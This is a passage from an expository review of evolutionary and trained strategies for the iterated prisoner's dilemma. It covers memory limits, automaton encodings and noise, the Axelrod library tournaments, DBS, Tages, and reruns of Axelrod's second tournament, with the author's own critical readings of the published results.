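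Schmid and colleagues tested this explanation by separating memory from the size of the search. They drew four random numbers for every player, then averaged them into two probabilities for a reactive player or one for an unconditional player. This made extreme strategies harder for low-memory players to find, and memory-one players outperformed them at every cost level. When low-memory players used the most extreme of their numbers instead of the average, the dilemma returned. The memory-one players had been held back by the size of their strategy space, not by the information itself.

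The same problem affects genetic algorithms. A longer chromosome can express every strategy that a shorter one can, but a search with a limited number of generations may find a worse one. Lindgren's duplications reduce this problem because each longer string starts as an exact copy of a strategy that already works.

### People with their memory occupied

People face a different limit, since they have to keep the game in mind while they play. Milinski and Wedekind (1998), in *Working memory constrains human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested whether this limit changes the strategies people use. Students played the repeated game either without a break or with a second task after each round, the card game Memory, in which they looked for matching pairs among 32 cards.

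Without interruptions, most students used strategies resembling Pavlov, and the rest used strategies resembling generous tit for tat. With the card game, the share of generous tit for tat rose. This fits the fact that Pavlov requires a player to remember both moves of the last round, while generous tit for tat requires only the opponent's. Students who kept using Pavlov-like strategies during the card game did better in the prisoner's dilemma but worse at Memory, which suggests that the two tasks drew on the same limited capacity. But the students chose their own strategies, so those who stayed with Pavlov may have differed in other ways too.

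The experiment tests how people use information from a single round, since neither rule needs more than that, and not whether a longer memory would help them. *The importance of working memory updating in the Prisoner's dilemma* (2015) later narrowed down which kind of memory load interferes with strategy use. In one of its three experiments, people had to keep updating the contents of their memory, while in the other two they just had to hold on to extra information. Only updating impaired their use of strategies. A player who follows either rule has little to remember but has to replace it after every round.

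In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) varied how much people could remember. Cooperation was much higher with minimal memory than with none, and highest when people could remember two previous rounds.

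## Automata, errors and the choice of encoding

Most studies of longer memory measure it by the number of past rounds a strategy can use. A finite automaton chooses each move based only on its current state, so researchers who evolve automata need a different chromosome encoding, and the choice of encoding can affect which strategies evolve.

### Writing an automaton as a string

Ioannou (2013), in *Coevolution Of Finite Automata With Errors*, used a string of 25 elements for automata with up to eight states, numbered 0 to 7. The first element gives the starting state. Each state then takes three elements: its move (1 for cooperate, 0 for defect), the next state if the opponent cooperates, and the next state if the opponent defects. Tit for tat looks like this:

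| Start | State 0 | State 1 | States 2 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 0 1 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 each |

State 0 cooperates and state 1 defects. Tit for tat never reaches states 2 to 7, so mutating any of 18 of the 25 elements has no effect on its play. A mutation in one of the other seven can turn it into a very different strategy. Flipping the move in state 0 produces always defect, and flipping the move in state 1 produces always cooperate. If state 1 instead stays in state 1 after the opponent cooperates, the strategy becomes Grim. In Axelrod's 70-gene table, by contrast, at least four genes have to change before tit for tat always defects.

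Crossover is riskier, because the numbering of the states is arbitrary. Here are two tit-for-tat parents that number their states differently, with a cut between state 0 and state 1:

| | Start | State 0 | State 1 | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Parent 1** | 0 | 1 0 1 | 0 0 1 | Tit for tat |
| **Parent 2** | 1 | 0 1 0 | 1 1 0 | Tit for tat |
| **Child 1** | 0 | 1 0 1 | 1 1 0 | Always cooperate |
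| **Child 2** | 1 | 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 | Always defect |

In Axelrod's encoding, crossing two complete tit-for-tat strings can only produce tit-for-tat strings, because each gene represents the same history in every string. Ioannou used mutation alone, without crossover.

### Two states can remember forever

Grim has only two states, but once its opponent defects, it defects in every later round. So no fixed number of the opponent's most recent moves is always enough to predict what Grim will do. Grim still counts as a memory-one strategy because the record of a round includes the player's own move, and if Grim defected in the last round, it is in its defecting state.

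This shortcut fails when players make mistakes. Suppose Grim defects by accident against a cooperator. Encoded as a list of replies, it responds to its own defection in the last round by defecting forever. Encoded as an automaton, it changes state only in response to the opponent's moves, so it stays in its cooperating state and cooperates in the next round. Without mistakes, the two versions play identically.

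Gaffney, Harper and Knight (2019), in *Memory depth of finite state machine strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, showed how to compare automata with memory-n strategies. They define *memory depth* as the smallest number of recent rounds, including the player's own moves, needed to determine the player's next move in every case. Their algorithm looks for two states that would respond differently but could both follow the same recent moves. It then extends that shared history further into the past, and if it can do so without end, the depth is infinite.

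One example automaton has two states and infinite depth. In one state it cooperates whatever the opponent does, and in the other it copies the opponent. It switches state each time the opponent cooperates. After a long run of mutual cooperation, its reply to a defection depends on whether the number of earlier cooperations was odd or even, which cannot be determined from a limited record of past moves. The strategy Fortress-3, which defects unless the opponent's last three moves were all defections, needs three states but has a depth of only three.

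Gaffney and colleagues applied the algorithm to 17 automata in the Axelrod library, an open-source collection of strategies. Thirteen had infinite depth, including four with only two states. The remaining four automata had three or four states and a depth of two or three. The number of states therefore does not reliably indicate how far back a strategy's memory reaches.

Some infinite-depth automata are among the library's best performers. Gaffney and colleagues take this as evidence that longer memories can outperform simple rules, but they note that equally good strategies with shorter memories may exist. Because evolution can easily turn a finite depth into an infinite one, infinite depth alone doesn't show that the old information is useful.

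### Two kinds of error

Ioannou evolved populations of 30 automata. In each generation, every automaton played 200 rounds against each of the others and against a copy of itself. The 20 with the highest scores survived unchanged. To fill each of the other ten places, the program drew two automata, favouring high scorers, and copied the better one with an average of one element changed. He ran 30 simulations of 500 generations at each error level.

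An *implementation error* makes an automaton play the opposite of the move its state prescribes. A *perception error* makes it register the opposite of the move its opponent played. Suppose A's state prescribes cooperation. If A defects by accident, or if B registers A's cooperation as defection, B goes to the same next state and A's next state is unaffected. The two errors therefore differ only in their effect on that round's payoffs.

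The distinction matters more for strategies that can detect their own mistakes. Ioannou (2011), in an earlier version of the same paper, gives the example of contrite tit for tat, which accepts punishment after defecting by accident but retaliates as usual after misreading its opponent. His automata cannot be contrite because they respond only to the opponent's moves. In this form, two Pavlov automata also take three rounds instead of two to return to cooperation after an accidental defection, counting the round with the mistake.

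### Which automata survived

The table gives the number of runs, out of 30, in which always defect was the prevailing strategy:

| Error rate | Both kinds of error | Perception errors only | Implementation errors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| 3% | 22 | 11 | 5 |
| 4% | 25 | 19 | 9 |
| 10% | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| 20% | 29 | 27 | 26 |
| 50% | 5 | 30 | 2 |

Many different automata prevailed at error rates of 0 and 1 percent, and all of them responded to their opponents. Average payoffs fell with each increase in the error rate from 0 to 4 percent. As errors became more common, a smaller share of the automata's states answered cooperation with cooperation, and a larger share answered defection with defection.

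The last row makes sense. If half of all moves are implementation errors, every strategy plays at random, so none has an advantage. If half of all perceptions are wrong, the opponent's apparent moves carry no information, so a strategy that ignores them and always defects does best.

Ioannou describes 2 percent as a threshold above which populations converge on always defect. The rise looks more gradual than that to me.

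With both kinds of error, always defect won 2 runs at an error rate of 1.5 percent, 9 at 1.9 percent and 15 at 2 percent. With only 30 runs at each rate, the jump from 9 to 15 could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.11). The 2011 version reports 19 wins at 2 percent and 22 at 4 percent, while the 2013 version reports 15 and 25.

He suggests that always defect wins at lower error rates when both kinds of error are present because two sources of randomness do more damage together. A simpler explanation is that the two rates add up, so that with 2 percent of each, a move has about a 4 percent chance of reaching the opponent wrongly. At 4 percent, always defect won 19 runs with perception errors alone and 9 with implementation errors alone. The average of 14 is close to its 15 wins with 2 percent of each.

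Ioannou also concludes that perception errors do more harm than implementation errors. He explains that always defect is immune to perception errors, while cooperative automata sometimes misread its defections and offer cooperation. The win counts support this conclusion, but his payoff comparison is weaker evidence. Two defectors earn 1 point a round without errors, but 1.12 with 4 percent implementation errors, because they sometimes cooperate by accident. Payoffs can therefore be higher under implementation errors even if nobody is trying to cooperate.

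### Why defection won so easily

Errors alone don't explain why always defect did so well. Ioannou calculated the average payoffs per round for tit for tat and always defect with 2 percent of each error:

| | Against tit for tat | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 2.25 | 1.02 |
| **Always defect** | 1.21 | 1.06 |

In a population of 30, two tit-for-tat players are again enough to outscore the defectors, by 1.10 to 1.07. By the same formulas, a lone defector among tit-for-tat players earns less than they do until both error rates reach about 18 percent, yet always defect won half the runs at error rates of 2 percent.

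Mutation is probably part of the reason. In every generation, a third of the population is new copies, most of them mutated. A tit-for-tat string has about a 4 percent chance of mutating into always defect and the same chance of mutating into always cooperate, which defectors can exploit. Ioannou reports that doubling or tripling the mutation rate strongly favoured always defect, and higher mutation rates also led to defection in the populations of Iliopoulos and colleagues. But cooperation evolved at Ioannou's normal mutation rate when there were no errors, so the errors also mattered.

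The average number of states an automaton could reach fell as errors became more common, and Ioannou infers that simpler strategies have an advantage in noisy conditions. This seems to contradict Lindgren, whose strategies grew longer when players made mistakes. But always defect needs only one state, so the average falls whenever it takes over, even if simple cooperative strategies do no better than complex ones. Lindgren also used much rarer mutations and a 1 percent error rate, at which always defect won none of Ioannou's runs.

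Doubling the maximum number of states to 16 did not change Ioannou's results. An earlier draft, *Algorithmic Bounded Rationality, Optimality And Noise* (Ioannou and Nompelis, 2009), described another strategy that emerged at an error rate of 4 percent. It cooperated for one round and defected for the next four, whatever its opponent did.

### Earlier automata

John Miller had already evolved automata with a genetic algorithm in a 1989 Santa Fe Institute working paper, published in 1996 as *The Coevolution of Automata in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. He compared populations that received accurate reports of their opponents' moves with populations that received imperfect ones, and found that the evolved strategies differed significantly.

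According to Ioannou and Nompelis, imperfect reports did not drastically hinder cooperation in Miller's populations. This may be compatible with Ioannou's results, because imperfect reports are perception errors, and with 2 percent perception errors alone, always defect won only 3 of Ioannou's 30 runs.

David Fogel also evolved automata with up to eight states, in populations of 100. According to *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, highly reciprocal strategies emerged from an initial population of defectors. Most of his runs lasted 200 generations and a few lasted 1,000, which was too short to show whether cooperation would collapse later.

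### Does the encoding decide the result?

The studies by Axelrod, Lindgren, Miller and Ioannou differed in much more than their encodings, so comparing their results cannot isolate the effect of encoding. Ashlock, Kim and Leahy (2006) varied the representation of the evolving players in *Understanding representational sensitivity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma with fingerprints*, and the level of cooperation ranged from 0 percent to over 90 percent.

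Encodings may produce different results partly because some cannot express certain strategies. For example, eight-state automata and Axelrod's 70-gene table can each express strategies that the other cannot. Results can also differ between encodings that allow the same strategies.

Van den Berg and Weissing (2015), in *The importance of mechanisms for the evolution of cooperation*, compared four ways of implementing the same set of strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game (in which cooperating is the better reply to a defector). In some versions, genes specified behaviour directly, while in others they specified a simple neural network that produced it. The evolved level of cooperation depended strongly on the implementation.

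In later workshop slides, Weissing (2018) gives mutational bias as one reason. Each implementation makes some strategies more likely than others to arise by mutation. A rough calculation for Axelrod's tables and Ioannou's automata shows how large such differences can be. If nobody makes mistakes, random strings play exactly like these two strategies with the following frequencies:

| Encoding | Tit for tat | Always defect |
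|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's 70 genes | About 1 in 294,000 | About 1 in 1,150 |
| Ioannou's 25 elements | At least 1 in 2,341 | At least 1 in 128 |

Tit for tat is more than a hundred times as common among the random automata, before any selection. It is also easier to lose tit for tat with automata, since a single mutation can turn it into always defect.

Weissing's other reason is hidden variation. Different networks can produce the same behaviour, so they can coexist for a long time until a change in conditions exposes their differences. The unused states in Ioannou's strings could have a similar effect, because a mutation that redirects a transition can suddenly bring one into use.

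Bernard, André and Bredeche (2016), in *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate*, found a related obstacle in a different model of cooperation. Solitary strategies were very unlikely to evolve into cooperative ones because individuals had to evolve a specific and fairly complex behaviour to coordinate with each other.

According to *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, the endless shifts between levels of cooperation described earlier occur however strategies are represented. Its authors, Julián García and Matthijs van Veelen, argue that the level of cooperation depends more on mutation than on how sophisticated the players are. Encoding can still have a strong effect, because it determines what a mutation can do.

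Evolving cooperation with a single encoding shows that selection can find and maintain it with that encoding, mutation rate and level of noise, but not that cooperation is the usual outcome of the repeated game. A failure to evolve cooperation with a single encoding is equally limited evidence against it. The early fall in cooperation followed by a recovery is better supported, because it appeared in both Axelrod's tables and Hourigan and Eck's automata. Claims about how much cooperation evolves need to be tested by repeating the experiment with different encodings, as Ashlock and colleagues did.

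## Strategies trained against more than 170 opponents

In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2017), Marc Harper, Vincent Knight and four colleagues repeated the experiment on a much larger scale than earlier work. They trained strategies encoded in five different forms against the same opponents, those in the Axelrod library, then entered the trained strategies in a tournament of 176 players. According to *Sophisticated IPD strategies beat simple ones*, a blog post by one of the team, nobody had carried out a larger numerical study of this type. Despite the paper's title, most of the training used evolutionary algorithms.

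### Five forms

| Form | What training sets | What each move depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | C or D for each history | The opponent's first moves and both players' latest moves |
| Probabilistic table | A chance of cooperating for each history | The same |
| Neural network | The weights of the connections | 17 numbers that summarise the match so far |
| Automaton | Moves and changes of state | The current state and the opponent's last move |
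| Hidden Markov model | Chances of cooperating in each state and of changing state | The current state, which depends on earlier rounds |

The best probabilistic table was nearly deterministic, since 52 of its 64 probabilities were 0 or 1. A smaller one, which remembers only the last round, cooperates with these probabilities:

| After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.12 |

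It forgives a defection about half the time, more often than generous tit for tat does, but once it has exploited an opponent it always defects again. Against a player who always defects, it cooperates about a fifth of the time and averages only 0.8 points a round. When the team trained a memory-one table without probabilities, they got Grim.

The neural network takes 17 inputs. Twelve record the opponent's first two moves and each player's last two, with one input for C and one for D per move. The other five are the round number and each player's total cooperations and defections. A middle layer of as few as five nodes combines the inputs, and the network outputs a definite C or D.

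The automata had four or 16 states, and training left two states unused in each 16-state automaton. The best hidden Markov model, an automaton that changes state and chooses its moves by chance, had five states.

### Sixty-four entries, spent differently

The most successful strategy was a lookup table called EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2. Like Axelrod's 1987 table, it has 64 entries, one for each combination of six earlier moves that can each be C or D (2⁶ = 64). Axelrod's table used both players' moves in the last three rounds. The newer table uses both players' moves in the last two rounds and the opponent's first two moves of the match. Two more genes set the strategy's first two moves, which are both C.

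The Axelrod library's source code lists all 64 letters. These are the 16 that apply if the opponent cooperated in both of its first two rounds, with the older move first in each pair:

| Own last two moves | Opponent CC | Opponent CD | Opponent DC | Opponent DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | C | D | C | C |
| **CD** | D | C | C | C |
| **DC** | D | C | D | D |
| **DD** | D | C | C | C |

Suppose it has been cooperating with tit for tat, which then defects once in round 10. The match continues like this:

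| Round | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved table | C | D | C | C | C |
| Tit for tat | **D** | C | D | C | C |

The table retaliates in round 11 and cooperates in round 12. When tit for tat retaliates in turn, the table does not retaliate again, so both return to cooperation. Two tit-for-tat players would have kept alternating defections.

If the opponent had defected in round 10 and then cooperated whatever happened, the table would have defected in round 11, cooperated in round 12 and defected in every round from round 13 on, earning 5 points each time. It exploits an opponent that does not respond to its retaliation. But it never defects first, so it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator for the whole match.

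The opponent's first two moves affect how the table plays for the rest of the match. The table cooperates in ten of the 16 situations if the opponent opened with CC, in seven after DC, and in four after CD or DD. After two rounds of mutual cooperation, it cooperates again if the opponent opened with CC or DD but defects if the opponent opened with CD or DC.

The opening is useful because it helps to identify the opponent. One of the library's strategies, Prober, begins D, C, C. If the other player cooperated in rounds 2 and 3, Prober defects from then on, and otherwise it plays tit for tat. The evolved table responds to the opening DC by defecting in round 3, so Prober plays tit for tat. The two then repeat a three-round cycle that earns each about 2.67 points a round. A player who had cooperated in all three opening rounds could earn at most 1 point a round after that.

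The opening does not identify every opponent. A version of tit for tat that defects in the first round also opens DC against this table, and the same cycle follows. Cooperating would have earned the table 3 points a round from that opponent. Training can still favor this play if it gains more against other opponents, such as Prober, than it loses here.

### Training and testing

The evolutionary algorithm kept a population of 40 strategies. In each generation, every strategy played each training opponent many times. The ten with the highest average scores survived, and the program replaced the rest with variants made by crossover and mutation, with a 10 percent mutation rate. Over the default 500 generations, a run tested about 15,000 candidates, compared with at most 1,000 in one of Axelrod's runs.

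The team trained the probabilistic tables by *particle swarm optimisation*. This method uses a group of candidates, each a list of numbers, and repeatedly moves each one towards the best list it has found itself and the best the group has found. Harper and colleagues say an evolutionary algorithm would also have worked.

The tournament included 176 strategies, 53 of which use chance. Each pair played 200 turns with the conventional payoffs, and the team repeated the tournament 50,000 times. Players did not know the length of the match or the identity of their opponent. The team excluded strategies that broke these rules, such as any that defected on the last turn, from the tournament but not necessarily from training.

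### The trained strategies take the top eleven places

| Place | Strategy | Points per turn | Matches in which it outscored its opponent (median, of 175) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lookup table with opening moves | 2.955 | 48 |
| 2 | Hidden Markov model, 5 states | 2.954 | 41 |
| 3 | Automaton, 16 states | 2.952 | 57 |
| 4 | Probabilistic table with opening moves | 2.938 | 41 |
| 10 | Probabilistic table, memory one | 2.901 | 43 |
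| 12 | DBS (hand-designed) | 2.857 | 32 |
| 15 | Omega tit for tat (hand-designed) | 2.841 | 35 |

The top eleven strategies had all been trained to maximise their own score. The best of them, a lookup table, outscored DBS, the best hand-designed strategy, by about 0.1 points a turn, or 20 points over a match. That gap was large compared with the variation due to chance. In 50,000 repetitions of the tournament, the lookup table never finished below eighth and DBS never finished above ninth.

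Tit for tat won none of the repetitions. It also did not win a larger tournament of the library's strategies, reported in *A new preprint* (2025).

The top scorers never defected first, and they cooperated with one another. Against weaker players they also opened by cooperating, but soon retaliated. They did not need to outscore their opponents to earn a high total score. Always defect outscored about 162 of its 175 opponents, more than three times as many as the lookup table did, and none of the top 15 scorers was among the top 15 by matches won. These results support Axelrod's advice not to be envious, although tit for tat itself did not do well in this field.

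The results gave less support to his praise for simplicity. DBS, the only human-designed strategy that did consistently well, is much more complex than tit for tat, and according to the paper's preprint, designing complex strategies "appears to be difficult for humans".

Strategies trained to maximize their own score also learned to cooperate, although the training did not directly reward cooperation. Harper and colleagues suggest that this was partly because several opponents retaliate harshly. A strategy trained against players who never retaliate would have learned to defect, as the early generations of Axelrod's populations did.

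The form of the strategy made little difference to the best scores. The top three strategies each had a different form, and their scores were only 0.003 points apart. Ashlock and colleagues and van den Berg and Weissing found strong effects of encoding, but on how much cooperation evolved. Here the opponents were fixed, so the target was stable and a long search could approach it in several ways.

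Longer memory helped slightly. The best memory-one strategy scored 2.901, and adding the opponent's first move raised this to 2.912. The lookup table, which uses two recent rounds and two opening moves, scored 2.955. Memory isn't the only difference, since the first two strategies are probabilistic and the third is not, but a probabilistic version of the larger table scored 2.938, still higher than the first two.

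### Noise and the strategy that waits

The team then ran the tournament with a 5 percent chance that any move would be flipped. DBS came first:

| Strategy | Without noise | With 5% noise |
|---|---|---|
| DBS | 2.857 | 2.573 |
| Neural network, trained with noise | 2.864 | 2.534 |
| 16-state automaton, trained with noise | 2.919 | 2.515 |
| Neural network, trained without noise | 2.912 | 2.410 |
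| Hidden Markov model | 2.954 | 2.392 |
| 16-state automaton, trained without noise | 2.952 | 2.375 |

DBS won more than three quarters of the repetitions and never finished lower than third. Au and Nau (2006), in *Accident or Intention*, designed it to tell mistakes from deliberate changes of behaviour. They called it the Derived Belief Strategy, though Harper and colleagues write "Desired". It works as follows:

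1. DBS keeps a model of how likely the opponent is to cooperate after each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. It starts by assuming that the opponent plays tit for tat.
2. If the opponent keeps responding to an outcome in the same way, DBS treats that response as a fixed rule.
3. When a move breaks a fixed rule, DBS does not change its model at once. It assumes for the moment that the rule still holds and counts further violations.
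4. If the violations continue, it concludes that the opponent has really changed and revises the model.
5. In every round it searches through possible future moves and picks the one that should earn the most against the current model.

If tit for tat defects by accident after a long period of cooperation, DBS carries on cooperating. It loses 3 points in that round, and both cooperate again in the next. Because DBS waits before retaliating, it responds late to an opponent who really has started to defect. Au and Nau considered this a small drawback, since in their experience mutual defection was hard to leave once it had begun.

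Nine programs of this kind competed in a 2005 tournament with 165 contestants and 10 percent noise, and seven finished in the top ten. The best came third, behind two programs that were each helped by a group of other entries designed to give them points.

DBS came twelfth without noise, and Harper and colleagues found that DBS with its default settings did not win at 1 percent noise. Its thresholds may be too tolerant when most defections are deliberate. It also took six times as long to run as the 16-state automaton trained with noise, and the Axelrod library marks it as slow.

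The 16-state automaton trained with noise scored 0.14 points more in the noisy tournament than the one trained without noise, and only 0.03 points less in the tournament without noise. Both kinds of automaton were nice and successful, and the better choice depends on how often mistakes occur.

Noise hurt the tables most. All four tables that placed in the first eleven without noise dropped out of the top 15 when it was added. The only table there was a probabilistic one trained with noise, which came eleventh. Harper and colleagues explain that with a record of just two rounds, it is easy to confuse accidents with probes, apologies and retaliation.

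The letters of the winning table show that if one of two copies of the strategy defects by accident in the middle of a match, the two then alternate between mutual defection and mutual cooperation, starting with defection. They each average 2 points a round until another mistake occurs, less than two tit-for-tat players would in the same position.

A mistake in the opening is worse than a later one. If tit for tat accidentally defects in round 10, the table loses about 4 points in total. If the accident happens in round 2, the table classifies tit for tat as a player that opened CD. The two then fall into a cycle that earns each 2 points a round, and the misleading opening remains part of the table's input for the rest of the match. At 5 percent noise, at least one of the opponent's first two moves is flipped in almost one match in ten.

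### Opponents seen in training

As in Axelrod's 1987 runs, the strategies trained against a large share of the opponents they later faced in the team's tests, whereas most entries in the library were not written for these opponents. Part of the lead could come from learning how particular programs behave, as the response to Prober illustrates.

Repeating the tournament 50,000 times does not address this, because the same 176 players take part every time. The repetitions only average out the randomness in the 53 strategies that use chance. A stronger test would train strategies against some of the opponents and score them only against the others.

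The team had trained most of the strategies on an earlier version of the library, which lacked DBS and several other players, so these strategies happened to face a few opponents they had not trained against. They still finished ahead of DBS, but a few new opponents among 175 can't show how well they would do against a wholly new field. They might have beaten DBS by more if they had trained against it.

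In *Experimenting with a high performing evolved strategy in other environments* (2015), Vincent Knight tested an earlier evolved lookup table, which was then leading the library's tournament of 108 strategies, against random groups of up to 25 opponents, with 20 groups of each size. He concluded that it still did well.

His figures do not support this very strongly. His fitted line puts the evolved table at about twelfth when there are 25 opponents, in the middle of the field. Tit for tat is about thirteenth, and unconditional cooperation does slightly better than both. Knight suspected that the random fields favored cooperators too much. The ranks may also have been miscalculated, since these are surprisingly poor results for a strategy that led the full tournament. All the opponents came from the same library, so even a better result would not have shown that the table could handle unfamiliar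 ones.

The results also depend on which strategies are in the library. It has five versions of generous tit for tat, five players that cooperate at random with different probabilities, and ten that cooperate or defect according to what the opponent has done most often. Each version counts as a full opponent. Nobody chose these proportions to represent the strategies a player might really meet, whereas Axelrod weighted his eight opponents to predict scores in a whole tournament. The team notes that the best settings depend on the opponents in the library and that the leading strategies sometimes change places as it grows. The preprint mentions that the probabilistic table had once outperformed the lookup table.

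People also helped to design the evolved strategies. They decided that the tables would include opening moves, how many rounds the tables would cover and which 17 numbers the network would receive. For the automaton, the team chose only the number of states, and training determined whether it would remember the opening. It still came within 0.003 points of the winning table, so success did not depend on people choosing the inputs, at least without noise.

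### Evolving a model during the match

A player can avoid relying on familiar opponents by running its evolutionary algorithm during the match. *Exploiting Evolutionary Modeling to Prevail in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Tournaments* (Gaudesi, Piccolo and colleagues, 2016) describes a player called Tages that has no training phase. In each round, Tages uses an evolutionary algorithm to find an automaton that could have produced the opponent's moves so far. It then simulates every possible sequence of its own next few moves against this automaton and plays the first move of the best sequence.

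Tages evolves a population of 100 candidate models for up to 300 generations, so it may consider 30,000 new models before a single move. The algorithm prefers models that fit the record, have few states and play well themselves, the last on the assumption that opponents are usually competent. The models are automata that can have several possible next states for the same move, which lets them represent uncertainty.

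Tages can find the right reply even when its model of the opponent is wrong. Against a strategy that defects if its opponent defected in any of the last three rounds, Tages usually got the details of the automaton wrong, but all its models implied that it should always cooperate, which was the right reply.

Gaudesi and colleagues ran 100,000 random tournaments for each size from five to 30 players, drawing the players from a list of 37. The table gives the percentage of tournaments each player won among those it took part in:

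| Player | 5 players | 15 players | 30 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tages | 75.5 | 78.7 | 92.4 |
| Generous tit for tat (q = 1/3) | 40.0 | 31.4 | 10.8 |
| Omega tit for tat | 36.2 | 27.3 | 6.9 |
| Tit for tat | 18.6 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

One of the opponents, Pavlov, seems to have been faulty. In the separate one-to-one tests, Tages averaged 4.97 points a round against it, but no opponent can average more than 3 in a long game against the rule the paper gives for Pavlov. The Pavlov program probably cooperated all the time. If the same version played in the tournaments, it would have added nearly 0.07 points a round to Tages's average in a field of 30. That might account for some of Tages's victories, but probably not for all of its large lead.

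Tages did badly against Press and Dyson's strategies that force an unequal split, averaging only 1.18 points a round against one of them. Gaudesi and colleagues attribute this to Tages's assumption that opponents try to maximise their own scores.

Tages also did badly against itself. Two copies averaged about 1.4 points each, because each found the other too hard to model and drifted into defection. A weakened copy, with a tenth of the population and a tenth of the generations, beat the full version by 2.06 points to 1.62. The weakened copy's simpler models were less closely fitted to accidental details of the record. Tages can win a tournament as the only player of its kind, but a population of such players would cooperate very little.

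Tages was not among the 176 players in Harper and colleagues' tournament, so its results can't be compared directly with those of the trained strategies. A trained table needs a long search beforehand but then plays almost instantly, while Tages needs a new search for every move.

### Rewarding cooperation itself

Both projects judged players by their own scores. Finocchiaro and Mathias, in *Evolutionary Optimization of Cooperative Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked whether adding mutual cooperation as a goal during evolution would make players score better later. They evolved four groups side by side, each with two goals:

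| Group | First goal | Second goal |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | High own score | Low opponent's score |
| Communal | High own score | High opponent's score |
| Cooperative | High own score | Many rounds of mutual cooperation |
| Selfless | High opponent's score | Many rounds of mutual cooperation |

The algorithm judges earnings and cooperation separately. It prefers one player to another if the first is at least as good on both and better on one. A player who earns more but cooperates less is neither better nor worse than one who earns less but cooperates more, so both can survive. Players bred only within their own group, but players from all groups competed in the same matches.

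Finocchiaro and Mathias used four encodings, including Axelrod's 64-entry table and a 16-state automaton. They evolved players for 5,000 generations against either one another or 17 standard strategies. As controls, they evolved other players with a single goal, either a high score for themselves or a small difference between the two players' scores. These choices gave 48 types of evolved player, all of which then met the 17 standard strategies in 1,000 tournaments where only a player's own score counted.

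The best type was a Cooperative player with Axelrod's table that had evolved among other evolving players. Cooperative players took six of the top 15 places, although they made up only eight of the 65 types. When mutual cooperation was the only goal, the results were so poor that the researchers left them out.

These results suggest that a reward for mutual cooperation can be useful when combined with a reward for one's own score. It may stop players from specialising in exploiting the opponents in their population. But the tournament favoured cooperators, since 24 of the 65 types had evolved to value either mutual cooperation or the opponent's score. Mutual cooperation is easier to establish in such a field than among opponents that evolved only to benefit themselves.

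The result reversed when each move had a 5 percent chance of being flipped during both evolution and testing. The five best types were then all selfish, counting both the Selfish group and players who pursued only their own score. Cooperation was also partly built into the fitness of the players that won without noise, so their success does not explain how it could arise among players rewarded only for their own scores. Harper and colleagues' strategies are better evidence on that question, because they became nice without any reward for it, in a field where many opponents punished defection.

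## Evolved strategies against new opponents, noise and changing populations

Harper and colleagues' trained strategies won their tournament, but most of them had already played the same opponents in training. The 63 entries to Axelrod's second tournament are a partial test against other opponents, since people wrote them decades earlier to play a different set of competitors. Knight and colleagues revived the original code and ran old and new strategies in the same tournaments.

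### Rerunning Axelrod's second tournament

Axelrod ran the tournament once, and each pair met five times in games whose lengths he had drawn at random beforehand. He listed only four of the lengths, 63, 77, 151 and 308 moves, but gave the average as 151, so Knight and colleagues inferred that the fifth was 156. They then ran the tournament 25,000 times to see how much the result depended on chance, since some programs choose moves at random.

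Tit for tat won 63 percent of the reruns. Otto Borufsen's entry (k42r in the code), which originally came third, won 31 percent. Seven other entries won the rest. CHAMPION, the original runner-up, dropped to twelfth. Knight and colleagues had fixed a bug in its code, which did not reset its count of the opponent's cooperative moves between games. It isn't clear whether the bug affected the original result.

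They also asked what would have happened if Axelrod had received a few more entries. The Axelrod library had 209 strategies that were not in the original field, including the trained ones. Using the scores from one large tournament in which everyone met, the team calculated the winner for every possible set of one to four newcomers:

| Newcomers | Possible sets | Tit for tat wins | k42r wins | A newcomer wins |
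|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 84.7% | 14.8% | 0% |
| 2 | 21,736 | 71.7% | 26.9% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1,499,784 | 60.8% | 36.6% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 77,238,876 | 75.4% | 21.7% | 1.8% |

The paper does not explain why tit for tat's share rises again with four newcomers. Each newcomer only adds its own matches to the same totals, so a steady trend would be more natural. The exact percentages may therefore be somewhat unreliable.

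The first row matters most for the evolved strategies. No newcomer won when it entered Axelrod's field alone, so every trained strategy, including those that had won among the library's strategies, finished behind at least one of the original entries.

### How the field picks the winner

k42r normally plays much like tit for tat, but it has ways to get out of mutual defection and out of alternating defections. Every 25 moves it also checks how often the opponent has cooperated. If the opponent seems to be playing at random or defects very often, k42r switches to defecting.

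These additions were seldom needed in the original tournament because the entries cooperated in 75 percent of their moves on average. Many entrants had read about tit for tat's first victory and had written programs to cooperate with it.

In the reruns k42r finished only 0.017 points a move behind tit for tat, averaged over the whole field, so a small change in the field could have reversed their order. Against a player that tosses a coin for every move, always defecting earns 0.75 points a move more than tit for tat does. If k42r recognised such a player after 25 moves and defected from then on, it would earn about 95 points more than tit for tat in a game of 151 moves, or 0.63 a move. Adding two such players to the field would then have been enough to put k42r ahead.

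The rankings changed similarly when Knight and colleagues added the strategies from a 2012 tournament by Stewart and Plotkin. A generous strategy related to Press and Dyson's won, followed by k42r, generous tit for tat and tit for tat.

They then combined the original entries with all 209 library strategies, which made a field of 272. Trained strategies took 11 of the first 13 places:

| Place | Strategy | Origin | Points per move |
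|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lookup table with opening moves (EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2) | Trained | 2.802 |
| 2 | Hidden Markov model, 5 states | Trained | 2.788 |
| 3 | Omega tit for tat | Hand-designed | 2.786 |
| 9 | Original Gradual | Hand-designed | 2.757 |
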